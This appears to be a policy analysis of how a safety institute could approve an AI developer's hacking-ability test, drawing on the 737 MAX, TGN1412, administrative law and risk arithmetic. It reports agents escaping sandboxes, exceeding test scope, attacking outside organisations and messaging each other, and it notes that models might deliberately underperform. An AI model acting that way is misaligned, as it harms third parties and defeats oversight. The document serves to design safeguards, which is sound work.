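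The FAA approved the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017 as a new version of the existing 737, the twelfth according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS acted on a single sensor at a time. If that sensor failed, the software could repeatedly push the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

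Two pieces of information about MCAS did not reach the people who needed them:

- In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail's control surface about four times as far at each activation. Some FAA staff who dealt with airworthiness knew this. The FAA group that decided on pilot training did not, and it agreed to leave MCAS out of the training requirements. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived this group. A jury later acquitted the only one whom prosecutors charged.
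- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to react when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. House investigators found that several of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the simulator result, and that none of them told the agency.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. That December the FAA estimated that about 15 more might crash over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the fault. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

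The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but Boeing's later admission supports the main charge of concealment. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted" representation among the causes, meaning that the FAA's representatives were also loyal to Boeing.

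The FAA had far more legal power over Boeing than AISI has over AI developers. It could demand any document and ground any aircraft. But it had to know the software had changed before it could ask about the change. In the invented case, the institute would face the same problem if the developer gave its agents a new tool on the fourth day and nobody thought to mention it.

The period between the crashes resembles OpenAI's restart of its hacking test on 7 July 2026. In both cases a failure had already shown that the original assurance was wrong, and the responsible organisation accepted a repair, or the promise of one, as enough to continue.

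### What Congress changed, and what Boeing got back

Congress kept delegation but put limits on it. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020:

- manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command
- the FAA must approve each employee who acts on its behalf
- a manufacturer faces penalties if its managers interfere with those employees
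- the FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical design features.

The Act also set up an expert panel on Boeing's safety culture. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit and made it harder to interfere with its work, but that managers could still retaliate against the unit's members through pay and lay-offs. No rule can wholly remove that pressure while Boeing employs them.

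Since then the FAA has returned Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished aircraft is safe to fly and matches the design approved in its type certificate. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing them for the 737 MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. According to View from the Wing, a government inspector general found that an attempt to restore the authority in 2023 had no objective criteria, and that the case for the 787 was based on three inspections.

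The FAA was more careful the next time. From 29 September 2025, it and Boeing issued the airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks, as Le Journal de l'Aviation reported in *La FAA rend à Boeing l’autorité de certifier la navigabilité* (2026). After eight months, in which each had issued certificates for about 17 weeks, the FAA (2026) found "comparable production quality findings" and let Boeing issue all the certificates again from 20 July 2026. The FAA still inspects the factories. In May 2025, it had also renewed the Boeing unit's wider authority for three years.

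Alternating weeks let the FAA compare Boeing's staff with its own inspectors, a kind of comparison most regulators don't attempt. However, the FAA's announcement gave no defect rates, and Boeing's staff knew about the comparison. It also concerned faults in finished aircraft, whereas MCAS was a flaw in the design. Every MAX with the original software could have matched its approved design and still been dangerous.

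An institute could copy this method to check a developer's reviewers. In the 2,000-run test, it could read alternate batches of transcripts and leave the rest to the developer. If the institute found 20 violations in its 1,000 runs and the developer reported five in the other 1,000, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. But if the whole test contained only two violations, the institute would learn almost nothing from the comparison about whether the developer reported honestly.

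### The first dose of TGN1412

TGN1412 was an antibody that the German company TeGenero hoped would treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It activated T cells, which help direct the immune system. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) approved a first trial in humans, relying largely on TeGenero's laboratory and animal results. The trial began on 13 March 2006 in a private research unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo.

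All six who received it suffered multiple organ failure. They survived, but the NZ Herald reports that one lost his toes and some of his fingers.

Monkeys were a poor guide to a safe starting dose for people, because the T cells that reacted violently in the men respond differently in the monkeys that TeGenero used. The dose had looked cautious because the men received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, 500 times less than the 50 milligrams per kilogram that the monkeys had tolerated.

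A simple calculation would have given more warning. The share of target receptors that a drug occupies depends on its concentration in the blood (C) and on how tightly it binds (K, the concentration at which it occupies half of them):

occupancy = C ÷ (C + K)

For a 70-kilogram man, the dose was 7 milligrams in about 2.5 litres of plasma, or about 19 nanomoles per litre. K, the concentration at which half the receptors are occupied, was about 1.9 nanomoles per litre. The drug therefore occupied about 91% of the receptors (19 ÷ 20.9), so the first dose given to any human was enough to produce close to the drug's maximum effect. A dose that occupied only 10% of the receptors would have been about 0.001 milligrams per kilogram, roughly a ninetieth of what the men received.

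TeGenero's binding data were available, so an assessor could have done this calculation before approving the trial. The MHRA instead judged the dose by the usual comparison with animals, which was a poor guide for a drug designed to activate the immune system.

The second weakness was that staff started the infusions about ten minutes apart, without waiting to see how the first man reacted before treating the next. A longer wait would probably have confined the injuries to one person, even with the wrong dose.

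### The Duff inquiry and the later rules

The MHRA investigated first and found no error in manufacture or dosing that explained the injuries. The clinic had given the planned dose on the planned schedule. An MHRA inspector on the ward that morning would have found the trial going according to plan.

As *Further lessons from the TGN1412 tragedy* recounts, medical journals called for an inquiry independent of the agency that had approved the trial. The government appointed a group under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine. The group made 22 recommendations, according to *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*. Several concern the approver's dependence on the applicant:

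- Regulators should have access to independent specialists before they approve a high-risk first trial, as Applied Clinical Trials reports.
- Developers should talk to regulators earlier, before they apply, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Duff reports on clinical trial safety* (2006).
- Companies should share unpublished results and adverse reactions, so that a regulator does not judge each new drug only by its maker's file.
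- The first dose should go to one person, with enough time for a reaction to appear before anyone else receives the drug, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*.

Critics quoted in Chemistry World's *Experts release interim report on UK clinical trials* also wanted the trial itself investigated, which was not the expert group's task.

European guidelines of 2007 adopted the main ideas. For high-risk drugs, developers should start from the smallest dose expected to have any effect in humans, instead of working down from the largest dose that animals tolerate. They should also leave an adequate interval between dosing the first volunteers. The MHRA began to send high-risk first trials to an expert advisory group.

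The rules did not prevent another disaster. In January 2016, in a French trial of a drug called BIA 10-2474, one man went to hospital after several days of doses. The clinic gave the other volunteers in his group another dose the next morning. The man died, and some of the others suffered neurological damage. The European guidelines had concentrated on the first dose, and the 2017 revision covered later doses and when to stop in more detail.

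Starting with a single run would help less in an AI test. All six men given TGN1412 reacted to it, so dosing one volunteer first would have revealed the danger. But AISI's agents went out of scope in about 8.2% of runs, and at that rate a developer would need about 35 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation (1 − 0.918³⁵ ≈ 0.95). The institute in the invented case could still ask the developer to stop after the first 35 runs and read every transcript before starting the other 1,965.

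### Where the three approvals differed

CERN's reviews were the least independent of the three, but its evidence was the easiest for outsiders to examine, because they could study cosmic rays and white dwarfs without relying on CERN. The evidence about MCAS and TGN1412 was mostly in company files until people had been hurt. An AI developer's evidence about its network is more like the evidence in those two cases, because there is no natural equivalent of the test for outsiders to observe.

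Having experts was not enough. The FAA's engineers were capable but lacked a crucial fact. The MHRA had the relevant data but needed a specialist to ask a better question about it. An institute that hires one good network engineer could still make either mistake.

The possible harm also differed greatly. The harm from a mistake about black holes would have had no limit, so people demanded near-certainty. The error about TGN1412 could injure only the people who received it, and a longer interval between volunteers' doses would have reduced their number. Airlines were already carrying passengers on the aircraft when the MCAS error came to light.

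These cases are famous because they went wrong or frightened people, so they can't show how often reliance on an applicant fails. Duff said that clinical trials in general have an excellent safety record. The table lists the three cases alongside those from biology.

| Case | Could outsiders check the evidence? | Approver's own experts | Limit on harm if the assurance was wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
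| Recombinant DNA, from 1976 | Yes, anyone with a sample could test the weakened bacteria | NIH committee, plus local committees of mostly colleagues | Bacteria unlikely to survive outside, and laboratory barriers | No illness traced to the work |
| Field test of frost-preventing bacteria, 1983 | Partly, because the NIH announced the proposal | NIH committee, whose minutes repeated the applicants' claim | One test site, but living bacteria could spread | A court blocked it, and the test in 1987 found little spread |
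| Airborne H5N1 flu, 2011 | Only after the experiments | NIH staff, then a federal board at the publication stage | Laboratory containment only | No known outbreak |
| Large Hadron Collider, 2008 | Yes for the basic cosmic-ray argument, with difficulty for the rest | CERN's own scientists and advisers | None | No known harm from the collisions |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2017 | No | FAA engineers, but many checks fell to Boeing's employees | None once airlines carried passengers | 346 deaths |
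| TGN1412, 2006 | No | MHRA assessors, without enough specialist advice | Only the men who received the drug, but staff did not wait between them | Six men gravely ill |

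## Deciding whether to rely on unchecked safeguards

By the time the institute in the invented case has to decide, it will have checked some of the developer's promises but not others. It can test the network in an afternoon, but it cannot inspect the intentions of the developer's staff. The law gives little guidance on how much risk an authority may accept based on an unchecked promise, and more on how the authority must go about deciding.

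### The duty to make reasonable inquiries

In 1976 Britain's education secretary ordered Tameside council to go ahead with a school reorganisation that newly elected councillors wanted to drop. The statute let him intervene if he was "satisfied" that the council was acting unreasonably. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against him in *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council* (reported in 1977). Lord Wilberforce said such wording did not entirely rule out review by the courts. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information". Lawyers call this rule the Tameside duty.

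Authorities can meet this duty more easily than its wording suggests. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* (Tomlinson, Meers and Somers-Joce, 2023) explains that the authority chooses how to inquire and how deeply. A court should intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, not merely because further questions would have been sensible. The authority is also not responsible for missing facts that emerged later, unless it should have known them.

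Some claims still succeed. Birmingham City Council used compulsory purchase powers on a woman's property without looking inside it or demanding documents about who lived there, and in 2021 a court called this irrational. In another case, the Home Office decided a trafficking claim without resolving a conflict between two police accounts. The institute would make a similar mistake if nobody asked why a setup described in the application as "disconnected" had a server with an outside link on the network plan.

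In the closest English case to an unchecked safeguard, the Court of Appeal found in 2020 that South Wales Police had not done all they reasonably could to learn whether their facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential. The court thought this might be understandable, but held that the confidentiality did not release the police from their duty, which they could not delegate. That duty comes from equality law, so a court might not extend the same reasoning to containment.

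No court has applied the Tameside duty to an AI test, so its effect here is an inference. It probably applies most directly to the Home Secretary's power to authorise tests for illegal images, because that power comes from a statute. A minister who authorised a tester without asking anyone to look at the storage would be in a position rather like Birmingham's. However, Birmingham was taking someone's property and could easily have sent an inspector, and judges would leave more room for technical judgement in an AI case. But since July 2026, an authority can hardly claim it had no reason to suspect that a developer's isolation might fail.

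### Who has to make the decision

An authority can also go wrong by letting someone else decide. In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC*, the D.C. Circuit (2004) considered a case in which Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to decide which parts of their networks the established telephone companies must lease to competitors. For one type of equipment, the FCC made a provisional national finding and let state commissions decide on exceptions. A company that disliked a state's decision could ask the FCC for a ruling, but had no assurance of when, or even whether, the FCC would answer.

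The court struck this arrangement down. An agency may pass decisions to its own staff unless Congress has indicated otherwise. It may pass them to outsiders, including state governments, only if there is positive evidence that Congress allowed it. The court's main reason was that the public can hold an agency responsible for its staff, whereas with outsiders "lines of accountability may blur". Stephenson (2023), in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, credits the ruling with giving some order to earlier law that had looked to him like "a confusing mess".

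Agencies can still make approval conditional on another body's decision, if there is a reasonable connection between the two. They can also have outsiders collect facts or give advice. The court cited an agency that hired a contractor to survey psychiatric treatment centres, which was lawful because the agency itself still decided which centres to certify. But an agency can't "rubber-stamp" the advice, and a vague power of final review doesn't make the decision lawful if someone else really made it.

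If Congress gave a federal agency the power to approve AI tests, the agency could therefore probably ask the developer for network settings or hire METR to inspect them, but it probably couldn't treat the developer's conclusion that containment is adequate as its own decision. This is again an inference, and it is hypothetical for now because Mark and Scher conclude that no agency could run such a scheme without new legislation from Congress. Congress could also choose to allow delegation to developers, as it did for aircraft manufacturers.

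English law similarly requires a body that holds a statutory power to normally exercise it itself, although ministers may act through their officials. Home Office staff can therefore authorise an image test on the minister's behalf, but the developer can't.

### The assumption that nothing would leak

American regulators sometimes win in court after assuming that a safeguard will work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its licensing boards to assume that permanent storage of certain nuclear wastes would have no significant effect on the environment, so the waste would not count against a new power plant. A federal appeals court rejected this "zero-release" assumption, but the U.S. Supreme Court restored it in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1983).

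The Environmental Law Reporter (1983) quotes two very different descriptions of the assumption. In one, it is a single figure in a table that was cautious overall. In the other, it means no effect on the human race for at least 250,000 years. The environmental group that brought the case objected that the figures hid their uncertainty. The Supreme Court accepted the rule partly because the Commission had openly considered that uncertainty. It also said that judges should defer most to an agency when it is making scientific predictions within its expertise, rather than simple findings of fact.

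That distinction matters for AI tests because a small program can show within minutes whether a test machine reaches the internet, whereas nobody can check how buried waste will behave over thousands of years. An American agency that made an assumption about a new model's behaviour, and explained why, might receive the deference that the Commission did. An assumption about a network connection that anyone could have tested would be much harder to defend. No court has ruled on either kind of assumption, and the Supreme Court decided only that the Commission's assumption was lawful, not that it was true.

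### Reasons to rely on the developer

The developer usually knows far more than the institute. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators have limited expertise and information, while developers employ many of the leading safety researchers and can give them unrestricted access to models. It contrasts this with nuclear power, where regulators at first knew more than the industry because the military had developed the technology. If the institute overrules the developer's engineers on how a model behaves, the institute may well be wrong.

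But someone who understands a model may still be wrong about the machines around it, as Anthropic was about its contractor's internet connection. Schuett and colleagues also assume developers' incentives differ from the public interest, so they want regulators to supervise closely. They think regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. On that view, the developer's expertise is a good reason to let it design the safeguards but a weaker reason to let it decide whether they work.

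Delay also has risks. If the institute refuses the test, nobody measures the model's hacking ability, and the developer may release the model anyway. Mark and Scher worry that administrative procedure will be too slow for AI. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) doubt that evaluations can show a system to be safe, but still think evaluations should probably go ahead when their assumptions are shaky, because they produce useful information.

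If the institute refuses, the developer can usually still run some kind of test. It could run a simulation, or come back in a month with better containment. How much the delay matters depends on what the result would change. The institute could ask the developer what it would do if the model succeeded at 10% of the tasks, and what it would do at 90%. If the release plan is the same in both cases, the public loses little by waiting.

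Finally, a developer that might have to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. This incentive works only if the victims notice the damage, can trace it to the developer and can recover the cost. Most of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed. Schuett and colleagues add that companies tend to underinvest in safety when other people bear the losses, especially if they expect whichever company finishes first to win the whole market.

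Liability isn't the only pressure on developers. OpenAI's July incident led to bad publicity and a pause in training without any court order, and its managers will presumably remember that. Both came after the incident was public, so the strength of this pressure depends on how likely a failure is to become public.

### Reasons not to rely on it

The developer has a conflict of interest because it wants the approval and chooses what to put in the application. The same is true of every licence applicant, and regulators routinely approve aircraft and medicines from companies in that position. Developers themselves also disclosed many of the damaging facts about the 2026 incidents. The conflict doesn't show that a developer's claims are false, but it is a reason for the institute to start by checking the ones that would be expensive for the developer to correct.

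Shared blind spots are harder to deal with, because honest people can have them too. The developer, its contractor and the institute's own specialists may have trained in the same places and learned the same habits. AISI gave its agents internet access partly because this was common practice.

Blind spots also reduce the value of having several safeguards. Suppose isolation and monitoring each have a 5% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. If one mistaken belief about the model would defeat both, the chance could be as high as 5%.

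An institute can respond by bringing in people from other fields, such as a bank's network engineers. They would have their own blind spots and would need time to learn how AI agents work, but they would be useful here because they would probably make different mistakes.

The third objection applies especially to the invented case, where the developer proposes to test how well a model breaks through software barriers while using software barriers to contain it. If the model turns out to be very good at this, the test will have been much more dangerous than anyone thought when they approved it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that security has to protect against at least the abilities a model has already shown, but nobody can say how much further it should go. They also warn that a model might recognise a hacking test and do badly on purpose, which could lead its developer to choose weaker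 security.

The best reply is that some safeguards don't depend on outwitting the model. Physically disconnecting the machines from the network protects against a skilled hacker almost as well as against a poor one, because it leaves no connection to exploit. The objection also has little force in some tests where the model can't attack the safeguards. An image generator may produce illegal pictures, but it can't attack the disk that stores them, so the people who handle the disk are the greater danger.

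### What a safety case adds

A developer could present its argument as a safety case, the term Schuett and colleagues use for a written, step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The developer starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until each rests on a piece of evidence. In the invented case, the main claim might be that the test will not harm anyone outside the company. It would depend on three smaller claims: that the agents cannot reach outside systems, that the monitor will stop any agent that does reach them, and that no dangerous output will leak. The network settings would support the first of these, and the trial of staged violations would support the second.

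In "Declare and Justify", Barnett and Thiergart want developers to list the assumptions behind such arguments and justify each one. Outside experts would review the list, and the developer would publish it unless doing so would help attackers. If the developer gave no list, or the experts found the justifications inadequate, regulators could stop development of the model.

Their proposal covers claims that a model is safe, based on its failure to do anything dangerous in evaluations. It doesn't cover claims that the evaluation itself is safe to run, but the three assumptions they list for existing models have close counterparts for those claims. The right-hand column adapts their assumptions accordingly.

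| Assumption behind "the model is safe" | Counterpart behind "the test is safe" |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every way the model could cause harm | The developer has considered every route out of the test environment |
| A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real dangerous ones | A monitor that catches staged violations would also catch real ones |
| Evaluators have brought out everything the model can do | The developer built the containment for everything the model can do, including abilities that earlier tests missed |

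Barnett and Thiergart admit that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well. For risky systems, they want development to stop unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. Applied strictly, that could halt all work on advanced AI, a far larger decision than whether to allow one test. An institute can use the list without accepting the whole policy, by allowing only those tests for which it would accept the consequences of the assumptions being wrong.

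A safety case can help even when nobody can check its evidence. It shows the institute which facts the conclusion depends on, and often reveals a gap. If Anthropic had written one for its tests, it would have had to give evidence that the environment was offline. A reviewer could have asked whether anyone had tried to open a website if the only evidence was the contractor's assurance. A written case also makes it harder for the developer to deny its promises later.

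However, a well-structured argument can still rest on false evidence. OpenAI believed it had tested and validated its sandbox, so an honest safety case would have said so and the reviewer would have found no gap. A long case can also be weaker than it looks. If the conclusion needs four independent facts and the institute is 80% sure of each, the chance that all four are true is only about 41% (0.8⁴). If an inspector confirms two of them, the chance rises to 64%. The institute should therefore use the safety case mainly to decide what to inspect, and shouldn't count a well-written document as a check.

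### The chance that the argument is wrong

A developer may also put a number on the risk. The philosophers Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a number gives the risk only if the argument behind it is sound. To get the total risk, they add the case in which it is flawed:

total risk = P(argument sound) × risk if sound + P(argument flawed) × risk if flawed

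Suppose the developer in the invented case claims a 1 in 10,000 risk that the two-week test will damage someone else's system. The institute thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that the risk would then be 10%:

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.000095 + 0.005 ≈ 0.0051

The total is about 1 in 200, or 50 times the developer's figure. Around 98% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the developer did more analysis and lowered its figure to 1 in a million, the total would still be about 1 in 200. If an inspection halved the chance of a flaw, the total would fall to about 1 in 385.

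The institute's two estimates are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them. The table shows the total risk for other guesses, with the developer's claim still at 1 in 10,000.

| Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed: 1% | Risk if flawed: 10% | Risk if flawed: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 910 | 1 in 200 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 40 |
| 20% | 1 in 480 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 |

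Biomedical research and hospitals provide some evidence of how often careful people make mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The true rate of serious errors is higher, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospitals get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though patients' lives depend on them. None of these figures comes from AI containment, but they suggest that 5% is not an especially pessimistic guess for an argument that no outsider has reviewed.

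The chance of a mistake also grows with the length of an argument. A 1999 safety analysis of the earlier American collider used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk from one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one would be about 0.3%, over a million times the stated risk. Johnson reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of CERN's reviewers, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, and it's hard to see how anyone could be that sure of their own reasoning.

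Ord and colleagues sort mistakes into three kinds, which can help the institute decide what to ask:

- The theory may be wrong. AISI expected models that had behaved well to show restraint towards strangers.
- The theory may be right but the model of the situation wrong. In a 1954 nuclear test, Castle Bravo, the designers left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The explosion reached 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Anthropic's belief that its test machines were offline was a mistake of this kind.
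- The calculation may be wrong, for example because someone mixes up units or types the wrong network address.

Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary risks, uncertainty could just as well mean that the true risk is lower than claimed. But when the claimed risk is already extremely low, almost any alternative is higher. They also answer the objection that, because every argument might be flawed, the formula would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They reply that nobody knows a way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. AI tests differ because there is a known way for a flawed argument to lead to real harm, as happened in several tests in 2026.

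They also apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose the institute thinks there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and it should accept the developer's figure. The total is then 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0051, or about 1 in 1,700, which is still six times the developer's figure.

A more serious difficulty is that people can choose their guesses to get the answer they want. An official who dislikes the test can enter 20% and 50%, and one who wants it can enter 1% and 1%. The institute can limit this by fixing the highest total risk it will accept and working backwards. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 and the chance of a flaw is 5%, the risk if flawed has to be below about 1.8%. The developer then has to show that a flaw would rarely lead to harm, which the two sides can discuss with evidence.

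Evidence can also reduce the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the analysis and adding independent arguments for the same conclusion. They also suggest comparing an estimate's predictions about small, common accidents with what has happened. If the developer says that agents almost never try to leave the test environment, logs of blocked connections from its earlier tests should show very few attempts. The institute could ask for those logs before it accepts a claim about the rare attempts that succeed.

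### Four possible decisions

The institute can refuse the test, approve a smaller one, approve the test as proposed only if the harm would stay tolerable even if every unchecked safeguard failed, or approve it on trust.

| Decision | What would justify it |
|---|---|
| Refuse | A failure could do grave harm that nobody can limit or undo, or a safer test would answer the same question |
| Approve a smaller test | Harm grows with the number of runs, and the first runs will show whether the safeguards work |
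| Approve if harm stays tolerable when every unchecked safeguard fails | The institute has checked the safeguards that prevent serious harm |
| Approve on trust | The test is urgent, nobody can make it safer in time, and the danger of not knowing the result is greater than the risk |

The institute can also reasonably refuse approval if the developer won't allow a check that would require little effort. If the developer won't let the institute run a small program on its test network, the institute has some reason to doubt the developer's promise. But in the invented case no law requires the institute's approval, so the developer could go ahead anyway. Refusing approval would then work mainly through publicity, and the institute would lose any right it had negotiated to observe the test.

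Reducing the number of runs does little to prevent a first escape. If the network is open after all and agents go out of scope as often as AISI's did, even 35 runs would probably include at least one violation. The expected number of violations would fall from 164 to about three, which helps if each does limited damage, but much less if a single stolen model or piece of spreading malware could cause most of the harm. The developer could also make the test smaller in other ways, such as using a weaker model first or giving the agents fewer tools.

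The third option is for the institute to assume that every safeguard it hasn't checked is flawed, and then ask what would happen. In the invented case as the developer first described it, 2,000 runs of a capable hacking model would be online with no working monitor, the staff would be untrustworthy and copies of the outputs would survive. Few people would call that tolerable, so the institute should not approve the application as it stands.

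But the institute could approve the test after two fairly modest changes. The developer could physically disconnect the test machines while an inspector watched, and the institute could keep control of anything that might reconnect them. The developer could also have the model attack software written only for this test, so that leaked outputs would be of little use to a criminal. If the monitor then failed or a member of staff copied a transcript, the damage would probably be small. The developer would learn less about how the model handles commercial software, and it might reasonably argue that learning this was the point of the test. If the institute accepted that argument, it would also have to check how the developer stored the outputs.

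This rule assumes failure only for unchecked safeguards, and the developer can always avoid this assumption by allowing a check. The rule is therefore less strict than requiring an activity to be safe even if everything goes wrong at once, which almost no useful activity is. It does assume that all unchecked safeguards fail together, which is unlikely if they are independent. However, the institute seldom has evidence that they are, and one contractor's mistake can disable several.

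Modest changes would not be enough for some tests. If a test involves generating illegal images of children, even one leaked image would be a serious harm. The authorising body would have to check the storage and the staff's access to it, or run the test itself. A text-based test raises the same problem if it might produce a working weapons protocol.

That leaves approval on trust, in which the institute accepts the risk despite knowing that a failure would be intolerable. This could be right in an emergency. If criminals had stolen a model and were already using it, defenders might need to know within a day or two what it could do. The test would also add less danger than usual, because the criminals would already have the model. But an escaped agent could still hurt people whom the criminals had left alone.

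A developer's good record is a weaker reason to rely on its unchecked safeguards than it seems. A developer that has run 20 similar tests without a known incident could still have a true failure rate as high as about 14% per test, by the same calculation as for staged halts. Some incidents may also have gone unnoticed, as Anthropic's first break-ins did for months.

Whichever option it chooses, the institute should record which promises nobody checked and why it accepted them. Tomlinson and colleagues describe a case in which Lambeth council housed a family outside the borough and could not produce evidence that it had asked how the move would affect the children's schooling. The court inferred that the council had not asked.

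## Writing and enforcing the conditions

If the institute in the invented case approves the test, it also has to write down the conditions the developer must meet. No law requires the developer to seek this approval, so the conditions bind the developer only by contract, and the institute should get the developer's signature before any run begins. A minister who authorises an image test under section 111 has more power, because regulations can make it an offence to break the conditions.

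### From a promise to a condition

A condition such as "The test environment will be secure" gives an inspector nothing specific to check. "The environment will have no connection to outside networks" is better, but a developer might think it still allowed a supervised server for fetching software, like the one OpenAI's agents escaped through. "No machine in the room can open a connection to any address outside it" rules out such a server. The condition must also specify who will test this and when. For example, the institute's own program could try to open an outside connection from every machine before the first run and again each morning, and every attempt must fail. Inspectors would then agree on whether the developer had met the condition, even if they disagreed about its honesty.

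The table does the same for the rest of the application. It assumes that the developer accepts physical disconnection and targets written only for this test. The figures are starting points for negotiation.

| Subject | What the developer offered | What the institute could write |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A test of hacking ability | 2,000 runs of the model whose hash is in the application, against software written for this test. Every other target is forbidden, and the instructions for each run say so. |
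| People and places | Vetted staff only | Twelve named people and one named server room. Any addition needs the institute's written agreement. |
| Containment | A disconnected environment | No cable or wireless link leaves the room. The institute's numbered seals cover every spare network port. |
| Trial before the start | Nothing | The monitor halts all 300 violations that the institute stages, each within 60 seconds. The institute's program reaches no outside address. |
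| Hold points | Nothing | Work stops after run 35 and after run 300 until the institute agrees in writing to continue. |
| Stop triggers | Monitoring that halts any run that goes wrong | All runs stop if an agent attacks anything off the target list, a seal breaks or the monitor is down for five minutes. |
| Outside observer | Nothing | Agents run only while the institute's observer is present. The observer can stop them without asking. |
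| Records | Nothing | Transcripts, network logs and alerts go to a disk that accepts new data but no changes. The institute takes a copy every day. |
| Incident reports | Nothing | A phone call within one hour of any stop trigger, a written account within 24 hours and a signed statement every evening, even if nothing happened. |
| Deletion | Deletion at the end | Nobody deletes anything until the institute agrees. An inspector then watches the developer destroy the encryption key. |
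| Expiry | Two weeks | Approval ends after 45 days or 2,000 runs, or at once if the developer changes the model or its tools. |
| Harm to third parties | Nothing | The developer pays for any damage its agents do outside the room, even if it took care, and shows that it is insured. |
| Breach | Nothing | The developer pays an agreed sum, which is larger if it concealed the breach. The institute may publish the facts. |

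### Before the first run

The scope condition comes first because the later conditions depend on it. AISI had not told its agents to leave strangers alone, and a fictional target in Anthropic's tests had the same web address as a real company. The institute can prevent such overlaps by requiring fictional targets to use addresses ending in .test, which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. It can also exclude tasks with no known solution, since many agents misbehaved on such tasks at OpenAI and AISI. A reviewer would find a breach by comparing the target list with the transcripts, and the model's hash would show whether the developer had swapped the model.

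An authorisation for an image test in the European Union should also name the legal defence the tester relies on. From 2 December 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. According to its recitals, the ban should not prevent red-teaming where national law gives the tester a defence, so the tester needs a defence under the law of the country where the test takes place.

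The list of people should identify who is responsible for each safeguard. Anthropic and its contractor each wrongly believed that the test machines were offline. One named employee of the developer should therefore sign a statement that they have personally seen the isolation test succeed. Account and door records would show access by an unlisted person, but not the use of a borrowed password. An observer who knows the twelve people by sight could notice an impostor. Tlaie and Farrell also discuss accrediting evaluators, which could save each authorising body from vetting the same people again.

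OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests both had a route to the internet, which physical disconnection removes. If the ports are sealed, a broken seal shows that someone has reopened one. The agents also need to be separated from one another, because about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged messages. The institute can put a different marker word in each run's files. If a word turns up in another run's transcript, the separation has failed.

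The institute can also plant fake passwords to an outside account that it controls. If anyone tries one, the institute gets an alert directly, even if the developer has missed the escape or decided not to report it.

The trial of the safeguards has to use the same machines and settings as the real test. OpenAI had monitors that could read its agents' reasoning but did not run them on the evaluations that went wrong. If the monitor misses a staged violation, the developer should fix the monitor and have it tested on newly scripted violations. A daily hash of the settings file would reveal any later change.

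### Hold points and the nuclear site licence

A hold point stops a developer from deciding alone that a problem is solved, as OpenAI did before its restart on 7 July. The draft's first hold point comes after 35 runs. If those runs contain no out-of-scope action, the true rate could still be as high as about 8.2%, and at that rate the next 265 runs might contain about 22 such actions. If all 300 runs are clean, the upper bound falls to about 1%, and the last 1,700 runs might contain about 17. The stages grow as the evidence improves, so the containment should not have to stop many more than 20 attempts in any stage.

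These figures hold only if someone reads every transcript at each stop. At the speed of AISI's July review, the second stop could last a week or more, and the two-week test could take a month. A breach would be easy to see, because run 36 would be time-stamped earlier than the institute's consent.

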